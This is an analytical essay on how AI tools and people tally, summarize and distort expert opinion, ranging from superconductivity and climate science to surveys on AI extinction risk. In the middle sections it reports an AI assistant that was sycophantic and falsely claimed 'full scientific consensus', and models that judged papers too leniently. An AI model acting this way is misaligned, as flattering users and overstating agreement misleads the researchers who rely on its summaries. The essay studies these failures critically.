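Six positive results out of 20 are strong evidence that the treatment works. If it did nothing, each study would have about a 5% chance of a false positive, so on average only one of the 20 would be positive. Exactly six positive results are about 650 times as likely if the treatment works as if it doesn't. A meter would show the same studies as 30% yes and 70% no, wrongly counting each study that did not detect an effect as having found that there is none. A meta-analysis, which pools the measurements from all 20 studies into one estimate, would detect the effect almost every time.

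These calculations assume that the studies are independent and that journals publish all of them. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) warns that AI research tools inherit publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. This bias can make a tally wrong in the other direction. Suppose researchers run 100 studies of a useless treatment, and five are positive by chance. If journals publish all five but only ten of the 95 negative studies, a third of the published papers will report that the treatment works.

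The tally also depends on which papers the tool finds. In the McGill test, the free version of Consensus summarized at most ten papers and read only their abstracts. The writer got a favourable answer when he asked about the "benefits" of cupping, an alternative therapy that applies suction to the skin, and a more sceptical answer, based on different papers, when he asked about the "scientific consensus" on it. He also asked three times how safe acetaminophen is in pregnancy, and only one answer mentioned that the illness being treated, rather than the drug, might explain the reported harm. He still judged the tool fairly reliable overall, and eight AI products he compared on four science questions mostly did well.

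Tallying papers for and against a claim works even less well in alignment than in medicine. Many papers argue for or against a claim such as "interpretability will keep working on much stronger systems", but few test it. A tally also counts one team's five papers as five votes and leaves out sceptics who never write a paper. Papers that share data or assumptions are counted as if they were independent.

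Even labelling the papers is difficult, because experts often take positions between yes and no. In *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*, Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026) had three language models rate 6,858 quotations from 210 cognitive science articles on whether the authors thought certain mathematical models describe what the brain really does or are merely useful tools. Agreement between the language models was high overall, at 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.14 for the 859 quotations in the middle of the range, many of which were hedged or ambiguous.

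The drop to 0.14 is partly a statistical effect. The measure compares the disagreement between raters with the differences between quotations, and quotations from the middle of the range differ less from one another. But the study gives another reason to distrust a single "yes" or "no" label per paper, which would hide most of the variety in the positions a paper contains. Kucuk and colleagues sorted the positions into seven bands, from strongly against to strongly in favour of the view that the models describe the brain. Only 1.4% of articles stayed within one band, and 59.5% covered four or more.

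### Extracting a consensus on superconductivity

A more careful method gives each paper a graded score and publishes the rules for combining the scores. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, tried this on high-temperature superconductivity, the ability of some materials to conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Physicists have argued about its cause since the late 1980s. As in alignment, experts still disagree despite a large literature, although physicists can run experiments on materials that already exist.

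The team collected 179,538 papers on superconductivity and kept the most-cited 10% from each year. A language model scored each paper's support for nine possible mechanisms from 0 to 5. It found support for at least one mechanism in 5,446 papers. It also recorded the material and methods each paper used.

The results made sense. Different materials had different leading explanations, and the model linked mechanisms to the experiments that physicists normally use to study them. On a sample of 50 papers, the scores changed little when the team reworded the prompt or adjusted the randomness of the output. Switching to another language model changed the scores most. These checks show that the method is fairly consistent, but a model that consistently misread the field would also pass them.

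Cheng and colleagues then gave some papers more weight than others. They multiplied each paper's score by its number of citations and by a factor that favours newer research methods:

new score = Z × old score × citations × average of e^(−0.05 × age of method in years)

Z is a constant that keeps the totals comparable, and the average covers all the methods in the paper. Under this rule, a method's weight halves about every 14 years. If two papers have the same number of citations, one that uses a 20-year-old method gets about 2.7 times the weight of one that uses a 40-year-old method. But a paper with 1,000 citations gets ten times the weight of one with 100, so citations can easily outweigh the age of the method.

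The weighting changed the answer. For cuprates, the copper-based materials at the centre of the debate, it increased support for an explanation based on waves in electric charge density. For heavy-fermion superconductors, another family of materials, it increased support for an explanation based on magnetic fluctuations. Because the formula combines citations with the age of methods, these results do not show how much each contributed to the change.

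Superconductors made of a single element, such as lead or mercury, are one of the few cases where the method can be compared with a well-established answer. The weighting shifted support away from that answer, which is the conventional explanation that vibrations of the atoms bind electrons into pairs. The more likely reason seems to be that physicists have considered this explanation largely settled for decades and have little reason to keep writing papers defending it, so newer and more fashionable work gets most of the weight. Cheng and colleagues instead suggest that weighting can reveal emerging reinterpretations.

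Citations are a poor measure of agreement. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot tell whether one paper cites another to support or criticise it, and that citations do not necessarily reflect scientific truth. The team also selected only highly cited papers at the start, so even the unweighted result left out most of the literature.

The authors, who include specialists in superconductivity, write that complete consensus is hard to reach "even among our own authors". They see this as a reason to use AI, because a systematic method exposes assumptions that a single expert might leave unstated. Their formula does expose some, so a critic who thinks citations measure fashion can remove citations from the formula, much as an opponent of a dam could change the discount rate in a cost-benefit analysis.

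## Do readers trust AI summaries more than the summaries deserve?

An inflated or one-sided summary misleads only the readers who believe it. Whether readers trust a tool too much depends on how good its summaries are. If 90% of a tool's claims are right, a reader who is 90% confident in each claim trusts the tool as much as it deserves. The same confidence would be far too high for a tool that is right 60% of the time, and a reader who ignored the better tool would be trusting it too little. To show that readers are overconfident, researchers therefore have to measure both the readers' confidence and the quality of the summaries.

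Researchers have mostly measured either readers' trust in AI summaries or the summaries' quality, in units that do not match. Experiments usually ask people to rate their trust from 1 to 7 or from 1 to 10, and nobody can say which rating suits a text that is 80% accurate. An experiment can still show whether trust rises when quality stays the same.

### What citations do to trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2024 experiment in which 303 people recruited online each typed ten questions of their own choice into a website. ChatGPT-4 answered in up to three sentences, and the participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw no citations, one or five. The citations were bracketed numbers that showed a web address when the mouse hovered over them. Some participants got addresses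 from a Google search on the answer, and others got addresses that the website picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

ChatGPT wrote each answer before the search, so the citations could not have improved the answers. Average trust still rose from 7.73 out of 10 with no citations to 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, though the difference between one and five was small enough to be chance. This is a fairly clear case of borrowed authority, but the effect was small. Trust rose by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and it was already high without citations.

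A relevant citation has some value because it gives readers somewhere to check, but participants checked a source for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that cited any (9.77%). A "check" meant only that the mouse had hovered over a citation number, so participants probably read the sources for a much smaller share of answers. Five citations prompted more people to check than one did (58% of participants checked at least once, compared with 25%) but did not raise trust further. People who checked tended to trust the answer less, perhaps because they already had doubts or because checking raised them.

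The evidence that trust rose even when the citations were random is weaker than the paper's abstract makes it sound. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, relevant citations added 0.39 points of trust compared with no citations, and random ones added about 0.13. Ding and colleagues do not report a test of whether the 0.13 differs from zero, and the group sizes and the spread of the ratings suggest it could easily be chance. They did test the answers whose random citations a participant had checked. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, slightly below trust in answers with no citations, and that difference could also be chance.

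The gap between relevant and random citations is also puzzling. Anyone who did not hover over the citations saw the same bracketed numbers in both cases, and participants left about nine in ten answers unchecked. To produce the whole gap of 0.27 points, the few who did check random citations would have had to rate those answers about 5.4 on average, not 7.55. Some of the gap is probably due to chance differences between the people in each group. The analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from different people, which makes such differences look more statistically reliable than they are. The experiment is decent evidence that citations raise trust a little and that people rarely check them, but it doesn't settle whether irrelevant citations also raise trust.

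Ding and colleagues also found that people trusted answers to political questions about 0.3 points more than other answers. They suspect that participants worded these questions to fit what they already believed. If so, this extra trust would make the problem of one-sided answers worse, because research tools tend to produce answers that support whichever side the question favours.

### Text that AI has passed on many times

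In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested what readers think of text that AI has rewritten many times. They told Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to share the important parts of a text with the next AI agent, gave the output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and repeated this until the text had passed through 100 copies. A last copy rewrote the result for a human reader. In each of several experiments, about 200 people read either originals or relayed versions.

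In one experiment, every participant read two short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, one heavily hedged and one very assertive. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Hedged, original | Hedged, relayed | Assertive, original | Assertive, relayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Trustworthy | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
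| Convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| Confidence is appropriate | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |
| Would share | 3.19 | 4.20 | 3.10 | 3.65 |
| Would use sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Readers were no more willing to use sweeteners after reading the relayed versions of the two texts, but they found those versions more believable. They were also more willing to share them, by a full point for the hedged text. Sharing may be the more important behaviour for a researcher, since citing a claim in a grant proposal is a way of sharing it.

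Whether the extra trust was a mistake is less clear. Ghafouri and Ferrara's measurements show that the relays toned down the assertive text, although the two write that the relays polished the assertive language further. They wrote ten versions of the sweetener text, which ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness, and after 100 relays all ten were close to 4.4. Readers who trusted the assertive text more afterwards may therefore have been reacting sensibly to its milder tone. The extra trust in the hedged text is harder to defend, because the relays made that text more confident without adding any evidence. But Ghafouri and Ferrara had deliberately made the original unusually timid, and a scientist's ordinary prose might have scored better against the relayed version.

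Readers in the other experiments noticed when something was missing. The relays cut a 195-word news story about library renovations to about 50 words. On four factual questions, people who read the original averaged 81% correct, while those who read the relayed version averaged 42%. Only 1% of the second group could identify the councilman who had voted against the project, and that group also rated the story as less informative. Another text set out arguments for and against letting a controversial speaker appear at a university. Readers rated the original 6.46 out of 7 for fairness to both sides and the relayed version 4.46. Those who read the relayed version were also less confident in their own opinion, at 4.61 compared with 5.31.

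These readers noticed the loss of balance even though none of them saw both versions of a text. That is encouraging, but most adults already know roughly what the two sides of a free speech dispute would argue. A reader who has never heard the case against interpretability is less likely to notice that it is missing.

Real tools do not relay a text 100 times, but some of the damage came early. In the library story, a typical hedge had an even chance of disappearing in the first relay.

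### Unchecked reviews and illusions of understanding

We might expect people who write literature reviews to be more careful than the general public. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) surveyed 63 people, mostly researchers and students in software engineering, who had spent about 15 minutes with CoSLR, a review-writing tool. The tool drafts research questions, searches for papers and writes a report, and the user has to approve its work at three points.

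Participants rated their trust in the tool's summaries and reports without additional human checking at an average of 3.02 out of 5. Opinions were split, with 22 people (35%) answering 4 or 5 and 19 (30%) answering 1 or 2. About 70% of participants wanted more opportunities to intervene manually, so the group as a whole was not overly trusting.

Participants who expected the tool to save them more time also tended to trust its unchecked output more, with a correlation of 0.30. People who want to save time have a motive to believe checking is unnecessary, but a general liking for AI would produce the same correlation. Islam and colleagues did not measure how accurate CoSLR's reports were, so their survey cannot show that the 35% were wrong. But those participants had little basis for high trust, since 15 minutes is too short to use the tool and also compare its report with the papers. The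 approval steps offer little protection, because a user can complete each with a single confirmation.

Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist, argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that AI tools attract scientists by promising to overcome human shortcomings and so make research more productive and more objective. They warn of a subtler kind of overconfidence, in which scientists come to "believe we understand more about the world than we actually do".

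Even when a summary is accurate and readers are right to trust it, they can overestimate how well they understand the subject. A reader might learn that a panel of researchers averaged +0.4 on whether deceptive AIs can hide from interpretability tools, remember the number, and feel well informed about the debate without being able to give one argument from either side. Messeri and Crockett also warn of scientific monocultures, in which a few methods and viewpoints crowd out the rest. An illusion of understanding makes a monoculture hard to notice, because people who feel they understand a field have no reason to look for what it has stopped studying.

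At a March 2026 panel, which the research institute Data & Society published as *The Craft of Science with AI* (2026), Messeri recalled that she and Crockett had expected to wait about five years to find out whether they were on the right track. She thought ample evidence had arrived after two. She mentioned the growing number of scientific publications, which suggests that scientists are producing more but does not show that they understand less.

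In one of Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments, people who read a relayed text about data privacy rated their understanding at 3.39 out of 7, while people who read the original rated theirs at 4.71. If AI text reliably created an illusion of understanding, the relayed version should have scored higher. But on average it had kept fewer than one of the original's three perspectives, so its readers had good reason to feel uninformed. A better experiment would give people a good AI summary, ask them how well they understand the subject, and then test them on it.

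At the same panel, Nicole Nelson, who studies scientific methods, applied Porter's history of trust in numbers to the very large datasets that scientists use to train AI. Scientists cannot know everyone who produced the data, so they judge it by its visible properties, which takes different skills from judging a colleague. Alignment researchers who start to rely on AI summaries face a similar change. They may know which colleagues tend to overstate results, but that knowledge does little to help them judge a summary that merges views without making clear whose they are.

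### How good are the summaries?

The closest test of summarizing a contested subject comes from climate science. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes how 13 climate scientists and an assistant based on Google's Gemini wrote a report on the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries heat through the Atlantic. Observations, reconstructions of the past and climate models give conflicting evidence about how stable these currents are, and, as with many questions about AI risk, nobody can run the experiment that would settle the question.

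The assistant drafted an outline, the scientists revised it, and the assistant then drafted a full report, which the scientists edited section by section. Over five weeks in late 2025, the group went through 104 versions and finished with about 8,000 words and 67 references. The scientists spent 46.5 hours logged in to the tool and estimated that a comparable report would normally take 100 to 200 hours or more. That suggests the assistant made them two to four times as fast.

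The estimate is rough because no group worked without AI for comparison, and the log missed anything the scientists did outside the tool. Four of the 13 thought the assistant had made them more than ten times as fast, which would mean the work would have taken more than 465 hours without it. That is hard to reconcile with the group's other estimates, so at least some of these experts probably overrated the help they got.

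Buck and colleagues matched the sentences of the assistant's draft to those of the scientists' final report. About 94% of the draft's sentences had a counterpart in the final report, and 58% of the final report's sentences had no counterpart in the draft. The 94% doesn't measure accuracy, because a sentence counted as retained if the final report dealt with the same theme, even if its advice differed. In one matched pair, the draft recommends refining the statistical signals that might warn of a collapse, while the final report recommends moving beyond purely statistical signals because they are prone to false alarms.

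The scientists' two most consequential corrections concerned certainty. The assistant had written that there was "full scientific consensus" that the circulation was weakening, and the scientists contradicted this. They also lowered, from medium to low, the stated confidence that human activity had caused the weakening. The draft had left out evidence from ocean measurements that the circulation had been more stable than people thought. A reader of the draft would have learned a good deal about ocean currents but misjudged how far the experts agreed. Readers of summaries about AI risk often want to know the extent of expert agreement.

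In a survey afterwards, nine of the scientists reported partial trust in the AI, four reported none, and nobody reported full trust. Partial trust seems about right for a draft that covered the right topics but misjudged the consensus. Eight of the scientists had also noticed that the assistant was sycophantic, agreeing with its users too readily. The scientists' reluctance to trust the assistant fully is more convincing because they wrote the paper with staff of Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, so the group had some interest in a favourable result.

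AI does better when the task is to answer set questions about one paper at a time. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* also dealt with the unsettled question of whether a virus similar to one that causes mammary tumours in mice can cause breast cancer in humans. Three experts assessed each of 24 papers. The researchers then treated a language model as a fourth expert and checked whether adding its answers lowered agreement within the group.

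Overall, agreement with the experts did not fall for GPT-5 or the much cheaper GPT-5 Nano, but it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, largely because they were too lenient. One paper had only compared changes in mouse populations with rates of breast cancer, yet one Gemini model judged that it met eight of the ten criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer, and the other judged that it met all ten. A model that matches the experts may also share their mistakes, and 24 papers are too few to rule out a modest difference.

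The models did worst at finding contradictions within a paper. A human evaluator had found 13, and no model found more than one of them when it read the papers in full. When the researchers supplied only the passages that contained the contradictions, GPT-5 found 12, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 11 and GPT-5 Nano found nine. The models could recognise most contradictions once shown where to look, but a person who already knows where to look hardly needs the help. In the full papers, GPT-5 also reported two contradictions that did not exist, but it found five genuine ones that the human had missed, so a person and a model together would have found more than either did alone.

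Some experts prefer AI syntheses to those by other experts. *OpenScholar* (2024) presents a tool of the same name that retrieves passages from scientific papers before it answers a question. Experts compared its answers with 108 written by other experts. They preferred OpenScholar's answer 70% of the time when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 51% of the time when it ran on a much smaller model that its developers had trained for the task. Its main advantages were broader coverage of the literature and better organisation.

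Polish is unlikely to fully explain these preferences, though they are also a kind of reader rating and the experts could have been rewarding it. GPT-4o writes just as fluently without retrieving papers, but the experts then usually preferred the human answer, choosing GPT-4o's in only 31% of comparisons.

GPT-4o gave much better answers when it had papers to draw on, and such a tool can usually cite them, so it is generally reasonable to trust a cited answer somewhat more. This habit misled participants in Ding and colleagues' citation experiment because the experimenters had attached the citations to answers that ChatGPT had written without them, and the participants had no way to know this.

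### Forecasts that reality can score

Forecasting offers a firmer measure of quality, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Like a deep research tool, a forecasting bot gathers evidence, weighs it and gives an answer, in this case a probability. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which the forecasting platform Metaculus published in December 2026, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but it was 20 points in spring 2025.

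The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion on its own benchmark in July 2026, in an article titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. *The copier line* raises a good objection about the benchmark's market questions, for which forecasters see the current price in a prediction market. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it. A bot could therefore do well by staying close to the market price, which reflects other people's predictions.

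This is a serious criticism of the benchmark as a test of original judgement, but it matters less for summaries, since a tool that faithfully passes on a well-informed crowd's estimate is doing what a summary should do. The bots' authority, like that of Meehl's formulas, also rests on a scored record, though only for questions whose answers become known within months.

### Who trusts too much, and who too little?

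Readers from outside a field are probably the most likely to trust a summary too much. Li, Chen and Demartini (2026), in *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making*, asked 30 university students for their opinions on eight public issues, half of which involved chemistry. For each issue, the students read five short passages, some by AI and some by people, which reviewers with scientific training had screened for accuracy. For half of the issues, the researchers swapped the source labels, so that AI text was labelled as human and human text as AI.

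Students who knew little chemistry found it hard to reason about the evidence in the chemistry passages, so they relied on the conclusions. Doctoral students in chemical fields relied more on their own reading of the chemical information and less on the writer's conclusions. Relying on the conclusions did no harm in the experiment because the passages were accurate, but it would do harm with a text like the assistant's first draft on ocean currents, where the overall verdict was the least reliable part. An outsider who asks an AI tool whether most alignment researchers agree about something is in much the same position as the students who knew little chemistry, because outsiders need the conclusion most and are least able to tell when it is wrong.

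Some of the same students showed the opposite error, too little trust in AI text. The researchers had mislabelled the AI passages, and no one noticed. Three of the students interviewed disliked using AI text for decisions, yet they had found these passages useful when they thought a person had written them. They believed they might have decided differently had they known. That would have meant marking down accurate passages because of a label, which is as poor a guide to accuracy as a row of bracketed numbers. More than half of those interviewed considered AI text as useful as human text, and for these passages they were right. With only 30 participants, the study shows that both attitudes exist but not how common they are.

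Readers' trust best matches the quality of AI output when they are specialists using AI on their own subject. The climate scientists used the assistant's draft as a starting point, but they knew enough to reject its claim about consensus. Their expertise may not have protected them completely, since four of the 13 agreed that the draft had anchored their thinking. Specialists who refuse to use AI to find papers or extract facts now give up help that has done well in tests. So does anyone who dismisses a good bot's forecast for the next few months only because it came from a bot.

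A researcher still has to decide which of these results applies to their question. At the Data & Society panel, Kristin Branson, who develops machine learning methods for neuroscience, said that people trust a method after seeing it succeed on a hundred similar problems, but that in science it is hard to know which problems are similar. Asking a tool what a particular survey of alignment researchers found is much like asking it to extract facts from a cancer paper, and a good model deserves considerable trust on that task. Asking whether the whole field agrees is more like asking about the ocean currents, though the two answers may look equally well sourced.

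## What happens when expert opinion on AI risk is turned into a number?

In 2023, newspapers, podcasts and conference speakers repeated the claim that half of AI researchers think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. The claim comes from a real survey, but only 162 people answered the question behind it, and that question covered more than extinction. The median answer to a very similar question in the same survey was 5%. People came up with this claim without a language model, so a survey can lose much of its meaning before an AI tool summarizes it.

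### From 162 answers to a slogan

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. In the summer of 2022, 738 of them (17%) replied.

For the main question about risk, respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 14%. A quarter of respondents gave it 0%, while 48% gave it at least 10%.

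To find out what people had in mind, AI Impacts gave some respondents one of two further questions. The broader one asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 149 answers was 5%. The other asked for the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome. The median of 162 answers was 10%. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (Sundin, 2023) reports that 81 of these 162 respondents, the "half" in the slogan, answered 10% or more.

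These medians are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways together. Different people answered each question, and AI Impacts suggests that the gap could be due to chance or to people's tendency to find a specific story more probable than a general one. Chance now looks unlikely, because AI Impacts asked both questions again in 2023 and got the same two medians from much larger groups (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

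The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the founders of the Center for Humane Technology used the result in a New York Times opinion piece, which Stuff's *Hold your AI horses experts warn* (2023) quotes. The physicist Max Tegmark used it in Time magazine. Tristan Harris, one of the Center's founders, used it in a popular talk, which BroBible then covered in *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*.

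| Version | The claim, paraphrased | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Half of the 162 who answered gave at least a 10% chance that failure to control AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment | |
| New York Times | Half of those surveyed gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI systems | 162 people became everyone surveyed, and loss of control became any cause involving AI |
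| Harris's talk | Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that humans go extinct because they cannot control AI | Respondents became AI researchers in general, and disempowerment disappeared |
| Time | Half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction | Loss of control and disempowerment both disappeared |
| BroBible headline | Half of AI researchers believe AI could cause extinction | The 10% disappeared |

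The New York Times version keeps the disempowerment clause, which makes it look the most careful, but it combines the wording of one question with the result of the other. Its phrase "from future AI systems" describes the broader question, where the median was 5%, so fewer than half of those 149 people can have answered 10% or more.

They also compared AI to an aeroplane that half of its engineers think has a 10% chance of crashing. Sundin objects that nobody had a blueprint for that kind of AI in 2023, so the survey was more like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of jumbo jets. The comparison also lends the survey the authority of aircraft engineers, who can draw on test flights and crash records. The *Reactor Safety Study* did much the same with a table that set estimated reactor deaths beside counted car deaths.

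Sundin also made a mistake in his fact-check. He divided the 162 answers by the 4,271 people contacted and reported that the question had a 4% response rate. But AI Impacts had given each person a random selection of questions, so most of the 738 respondents never saw this one, and he counted them as having refused to answer it.

### How well does the survey support the claim?

The small number of answers is less of a problem than it seems. If the 162 respondents were a random sample of AI researchers, probably between 42% and 58% of all AI researchers would answer 10% or more. In 2023, about 51% of the 661 people who answered the same question gave 10% or more.

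A bigger uncertainty is that 83% of the people contacted in 2022 did not reply. If half of those who replied would have answered 10% or more, the true share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 9%, if no nonrespondents would have answered that way, to about 91%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires evidence about who replied.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods provides some evidence on whether the survey mainly drew people already worried about AI risk. The 2023 invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because questions about extinction annoyed them. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had given the subject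 little or no thought, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5%.

This is good evidence that worried researchers did not create the 5% median by replying in large numbers. It is weaker support for the slogan, which is true only if half of all researchers would answer 10% or more. Only the question about loss of control has produced that result.

The 2023 survey also defined AI researchers by where they publish, and its six venues did not include conferences on AI and ethics. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that those conferences are top venues too. She ignored her own invitation to the survey and suspects that junior researchers, who get less email, are more likely to reply.

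An accurate version of the claim is only slightly longer than the slogan. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of the researchers who answered, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as human extinction. The 38% comes from the main question about good and bad outcomes, which 2,704 people answered, and is down from 48% a year earlier.

Even a sentence that careful is easy to get wrong. In one passage, Grace and colleagues write that up to 51.4% of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance. That cannot be right, because the median was exactly 10%, so at most half can have answered above it. Their abstract correctly uses "at least". Many people answer such questions with round numbers, so the share who answer "at least 10%" can be much larger than the share who answer "more than 10%".

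"Extinction" is also a simplification. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction, and mentions some evidence that the share is low. Someone who expects humans to survive under permanent machine control could give the same answer as someone who expects all humans to die.

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The 2023 survey also asked when AI would be able to do everything people do. One group estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another group estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. For this, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2116.

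An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, but suggest some possibilities. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one at a time, and had tried to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles to automation.

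The format of the question also affected the answers. Some people named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the probability that this would happen within certain numbers of years, and their answers implied a date 34 years away. The published forecast of 2047 combines the answers from both formats with equal weight.

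Turning the answers into one date requires more choices. Each respondent gave three points, each pairing a year with a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps depend on judgement. The final date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, which may not be a typical researcher's answer.

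Readers can easily misunderstand such a forecast. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, describes the AI Impacts result as "the median expert answered 2061, and 10% answered 2026". This seems to mistake a 10% chance for 10% of the experts. The sentence is confident and properly cited, so a language model summarizing Field's paper could repeat the error.

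A 2023 study that Grace and colleagues cite found an even larger effect of wording. College graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of rare events such as death by lightning. AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own survey. It argues that a respondent who really means 0.0001% would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%, and that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers than those who have not. The first argument is convincing for the median, since many respondents gave numbers much larger than 5%, and it would be odd if they all meant tiny ones.

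### Which experts?

Field also asked people how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57, both slightly towards agreement. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, a clear disagreement. The whole sample averaged 3.13, but a sample with equal numbers of academics and safety researchers would have averaged 2.42, which would suggest disagreement.

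The figures for safety researchers come from very few people, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field also belonged to. All nine averages reported for them are multiples of one seventh, such as 11/7 and 9/7, which suggests that seven people answered. These figures are a poor guide to what safety researchers think in general, though they differ widely from the academics' figures.

The same survey can also support opposite headlines, so an AI tool looking for either view could cite a real statistic. A large majority agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two shares total about 120%, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both.

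The least concerned experts in Field's survey were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, such as instrumental convergence. A third of all participants had at most heard of the alignment problem. If learning the arguments makes people worry, a general survey of machine learning researchers will understate how worried informed experts would be. But people who already worry have more reason to read about safety, and people who find the arguments weak may stop reading early. Field measured familiarity and concern at the same time, so his survey cannot separate these explanations. The most concerned participants also knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so a sceptic has a reason to discount their views too.

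On other questions, the choice of expert matters less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. In addition, 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI's effects on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 42.0% of the public.

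The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance. If we treat the median answers as one person's forecast, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it passes 50% some time between 2050 and 2065. The article's heading leaves out the condition and says experts expect AGI "by 2050".

The panel forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI existed, not when AGI would arrive. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the panel, the institute had earlier revised its report after readers found an error in how it presented a similar question, about other people's predictions. The institute deserves credit for correcting the error publicly, but anyone who had already copied the original result would have had to notice the correction to update their copy.

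Another of the panel's forecasts can already be partly checked. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. A task's length is the time it would take a human expert. The median expert expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than seven months of 2026 remained, so the experts had probably underestimated how fast this measure would rise. This one result does not show how well they predict dates decades away.

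People who build AI expect much faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. According to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults took part, and the two groups held similar views of what AI could already do.

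The staff see new systems before outsiders do, which is a reason to take their forecasts seriously. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and many employees gain financially if others share their expectations. An AI summary that shortened the accurate description "91% of staff at a leading AI company" to "91% of AI experts" would hide both the staff's early access and their conflict of interest.

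### From interviews to an economic model

Individual probabilities spread even more easily than survey results. A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reported several together. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, had estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, with no date attached. Although the numbers are similar, Hubinger's forecast is much more alarming if Hinton meant within a century.

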